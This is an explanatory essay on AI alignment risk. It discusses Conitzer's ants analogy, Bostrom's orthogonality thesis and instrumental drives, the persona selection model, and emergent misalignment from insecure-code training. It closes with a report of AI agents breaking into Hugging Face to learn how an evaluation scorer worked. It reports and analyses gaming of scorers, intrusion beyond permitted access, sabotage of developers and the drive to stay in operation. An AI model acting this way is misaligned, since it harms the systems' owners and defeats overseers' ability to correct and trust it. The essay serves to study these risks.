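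Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism they rely on. Four speakers made five arguments that an AI's thinking could be so far outside human imagination that people would fail to recognise or predict it. Twelve speakers made 14 arguments that an AI would have goals that conflict with human survival. The counts for all the pessimistic mechanisms add up to 115, so the five arguments about unimaginable thinking account for about 4%. Speakers also used AI's difference from people as a reason for optimism. Five speakers made six arguments that AI will lack the drive to dominate because it did not evolve.

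These are the views of one podcast's guests, and language models sorted them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the comparisons between arguments. The figure of 4% may also be too low, because the argument about conflicting goals includes a claim about how varied minds can be, namely that most possible goals leave no place for humans.

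### Instructions in the wrong concepts

People write instructions and safety tests using human concepts. A tester might check whether a model lies, helps people build weapons or resists being switched off. If the model also has concepts that humans lack, it could pass all these tests and still pursue something that none of them covers.

Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human could have, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, makes humans the superior minds. He supposes that ants have gained control over what humans want, and writes short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve them. The arrangement succeeds only if the humans do what the ants would want, as ants understand it.

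In the second memoir, humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters and are free to act as they see fit. They have built anteater farms that stretch to the horizon, with a proportionate area of land for ant colonies. They release each anteater right next to a colony, because spearing it there feels best. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before anyone kills it. This makes the humans sad, but the system still gives them the most satisfaction on average. The ants have no idea what is happening, and nobody could explain it to them, because ants cannot form the concept of an anteater farm.

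The ants' own measure of success could be misleading. Suppose ten wild anteaters find a colony each year, humans kill nine of them, and farmers release 1,000 more carefully staged ones instead.

| | Anteaters at the colony | Killed in time | Left to feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Humans who defend the colony | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Humans who farm anteaters | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

An ant that counted dead anteaters would rate the farmers about 100 times better than the defenders. Yet the farmers would leave the colony worse off than if there were no humans at all, even though the humans mean the ants no harm. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the usual AI example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People can at least foresee that outcome, whereas Conitzer's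 ants could neither foresee the farms nor understand them afterwards.

The ants could try to prevent this by restricting what humans may do, but in other memoirs such restrictions also limit how much humans can help. In one, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. In another, humans may only give information. They can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infectious disease. The ants need humans to be free to act on ideas that ants lack, but that freedom also allows humans to create anteater farms.

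In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The council decides that some ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts the question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different from real ants.

### Whether people are like ants

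Conitzer also asks whether AI safety researchers have such a large gap in mind. A superintelligence might understand each subject only as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute to decisions. He doubts it would be so limited, partly because physicists have come little closer to an intuitive grasp of quantum theory in a century. This is weak evidence that we are near our limits, since physicists understand the theory well enough to design lasers and computer chips, which is more than any ant understands about a fungus.

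Ants also have no writing that humans could learn from, whereas language models have learned from ours. A model with an idea like the anteater farm could at least try to explain it in terms people know, and people could ask questions. People can judge some results without understanding how they came about. An ant that counted dead ants instead of dead anteaters would have noticed that something was wrong. But judging results doesn't help if the harm is irreversible by the time it shows up in them.

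Conitzer finds it more realistic that danger could come from a system far ahead of people in only a few respects. It might quickly create and release an organism that kills everyone, even if it couldn't keep itself running for a year afterwards. Such a system wouldn't need concepts alien to humans, since people already know what a pandemic is.

### Understanding values without holding them

A superintelligence that shared our concepts would know what we meant by an instruction such as "keep people safe", but it might not want to follow it. A successful con artist, for example, understands what the victim hopes for and uses it against them. Bostrom argued in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning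 and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the risk that a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant and not care. This answers the objection that a machine clever enough to cure cancer would know we didn't want it to kill the patients, because the risk doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding us.

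A better objection is that good reasoning improves a mind's morals as well as its plans. Someone who thinks hard enough may see that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. Four speakers in Koçak and colleagues' collection made arguments of this kind, including that an AI intelligent enough to destroy the world could also reason about ethics. But an AI could reason about ethics without acting on its conclusions, just as people sometimes break promises they believe they should keep.

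Much of the risk depends on whether there are moral facts. Conitzer suggests that if there are, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, and we might feel safer leaving decisions to it. But it would still have to be inclined to do what is right, and what is right might not be good for us. He asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard if that turned out to be right. Bostrom allowed that moral facts might motivate any fully rational being, but said that a system could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

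The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible so, like the argument from the space of possible minds, it can't be used to predict which goals developers are likely to produce. Training on human text might make decent values more likely without guaranteeing them.

LeCun's argument for optimism is that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and developers have no reason to build this desire into a machine. But Bostrom argues in his paper that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both would usually help it reach the goal. It would have this reason even if it did not enjoy power or fear death.

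The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show that a machine can perform well without a human motive. In 1996 Deep Blue offered the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". It lost that match but beat him a year later. It never cared about chess, though a human player who stopped caring would soon play badly. Deep Blue also never tried to stop anyone unplugging it, because its search covered only moves on the board. Bostrom's reply applies to systems that make plans about the wider world and take account of their own place in it.

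### A character or a mask

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to be fairly human. It argues that a language model can portray many characters, that post-training shapes one of them, the Assistant, and that each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

This would explain an odd experimental result. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code, without telling the user, found that the models also began to express a desire to harm people. The effect disappeared when the prompts in the training examples asked for insecure code. Suppose a network starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is careful and 1% confident that it is malicious. Suppose also that a careful character would write insecure code unasked once in 1,000 times and a malicious one half the time. After one example, the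 network's confidence that the Assistant is malicious should be

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

If the user asks for insecure code and both characters are equally likely to write it, the example doesn't favor either character and the figure stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare the effect of the request to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates a network's beliefs in this way, but the calculation shows why the request matters.

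If this account is complete, people can predict an AI's behaviour from its character, and its faults will be recognisable ones such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. These faults could still do harm, and Marks and colleagues warn that a model could come to portray the Assistant as resenting forced labour and sabotaging its developer in revenge. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* uses almost the same scenario as an example of faulty thinking, on the grounds that we can't assume an AI has human emotions without further argument. Marks and colleagues provide one, since a model can learn from human stories how a mistreated character behaves, whether or not the model feels anything.

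If the rival "Shoggoth" view is right and the Assistant is only a character the network plays, safety training might improve the Assistant's behaviour without making the underlying network safer. How much such training achieves depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from its character. The forum post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* discusses this question.

There are also possibilities in between. A company might train a model to keep users talking, and the network might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. None of the characters would aim to keep users talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it did. People could predict this from the training without assuming an alien mind behind the characters.

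### Evidence that could decide between them

Conversations with the Assistant can't settle the matter, because a skilled impostor would say the same things as a sincere character. Marks and colleagues therefore examined what models write when they aren't speaking as the Assistant. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a model with only pre-training might. This is evidence against the idea that the network always pursues goals of its own, but not against the idea that it does so only when it sees an opportunity.

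A less comfortable result came from another test, in which the researchers wrote a user's message that let a coin toss decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test, the model strongly favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

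The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or post-training may have taught it to expect that conversations with the Assistant turn out harmless. It would help to know whether the bias also appears in stories without an AI assistant.

Evidence from inside the network would be stronger. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activity that helps to control the kind of broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code can produce. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, which supports the persona account. The shoggoth view would gain support if researchers found harmful plans that relied on patterns first formed in post-training, served the same aim whichever character the model was playing, and continued when researchers suppressed the patterns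 for those characters. However, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that patterns from pre-training may be easier to interpret, so researchers could find mostly those even if the model also used new ones.

The answer may also change. Marks and colleagues think much more post-training could give networks goals that don't belong to any character, as AlphaZero learned to pursue wins without human examples. They did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they are unsure whether it will stay useful.

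### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of how well human terms describe AI behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

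The agents' motive is easy to understand, just as a student might break into a teacher's office to find out how the teacher marks exams. But understanding the motive afterwards is much easier than predicting what the agents would do. They broke into a company's computers while keeping to their rule against manipulating people. The agents failed at what Pachocki calls value alignment, which means acting on sound principles in unfamiliar or confusing situations. Pachocki distinguishes this from goal alignment, which means trying to do the task the AI has been given.

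We can't tell from the incident whether the motive belonged to a character the model had learned to play. Human text describes many hackers who want to know how a system works, so the model could have learned the part from them. But reinforcement learning rewards high scores, and a model trained this way might take an interest in whatever scores it even if it had never read about a hacker. Either source could produce the same motive, so we can describe the motive in human terms without knowing whether it came from human text.

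### If people merge with AI

Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, which leaves out the possibility of merging with AI. Merging would certainly change the ants' situation, since an ant with a large enough mind could understand an anteater farm. But it would not necessarily solve the problem of controlling AI. If an implant supplied most of a person's ideas, it would still matter whether the implant served that person's aims or others it had acquired in training.

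An AI might be harder to control if it were implanted in a person's brain. Someone who uses a separate AI system can compare what it does with what they asked for, and can turn it off. Someone with an implant would have to check it using judgment that the implant had already influenced, and turning it off could mean losing memories or abilities they had come to depend on. Other people would also have less right to intervene, because disabling part of a person is much more serious than shutting down a computer.

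Even if the human part stayed in charge, everyone else would have to live with someone with vastly greater abilities and ordinary human ambitions. People who hadn't merged would be in much the same position as the ants. Merging is also unlikely to help with the first superintelligent machines, which could arrive before anyone has built a suitable implant.

### If AI is our descendant

Some people worry less about losing control of AI because they see it as humanity's heir. In Koçak and colleagues' collection, some optimists and pessimists made nearly the same forecast and differed mainly on whether to welcome it. Four speakers were optimistic because machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. Two were pessimistic because they thought humans are too fragile to last and the distant future will belong to machines.

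One way to separate these questions is to write the expected loss from extinction as

expected loss = *p* × (*D* + *H* − *M*)

Here *p* is the probability that AI wipes out humanity, *D* is the loss to the people it kills, *H* is the value of the future humans would otherwise have had, and *M* is the value of the future the machines have instead. Someone who regards AI as our descendant may put a higher value on *M*, but that view doesn't change *p*. If *M* is as large as *H*, the two cancel, leaving *D*, which includes the death of everyone alive at the time.

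Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. If machines killed everyone and went on to have a wonderful future, this might not count. Under this definition, two people who agreed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone could give very different figures for existential risk, depending on how they valued the machines' future.

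People's attitudes could still affect the probability of human extinction indirectly. Someone who expects AI to be a worthy successor to humanity has less reason to delay building it or to pay for safeguards, and if enough developers and governments agreed, extinction would become more likely.
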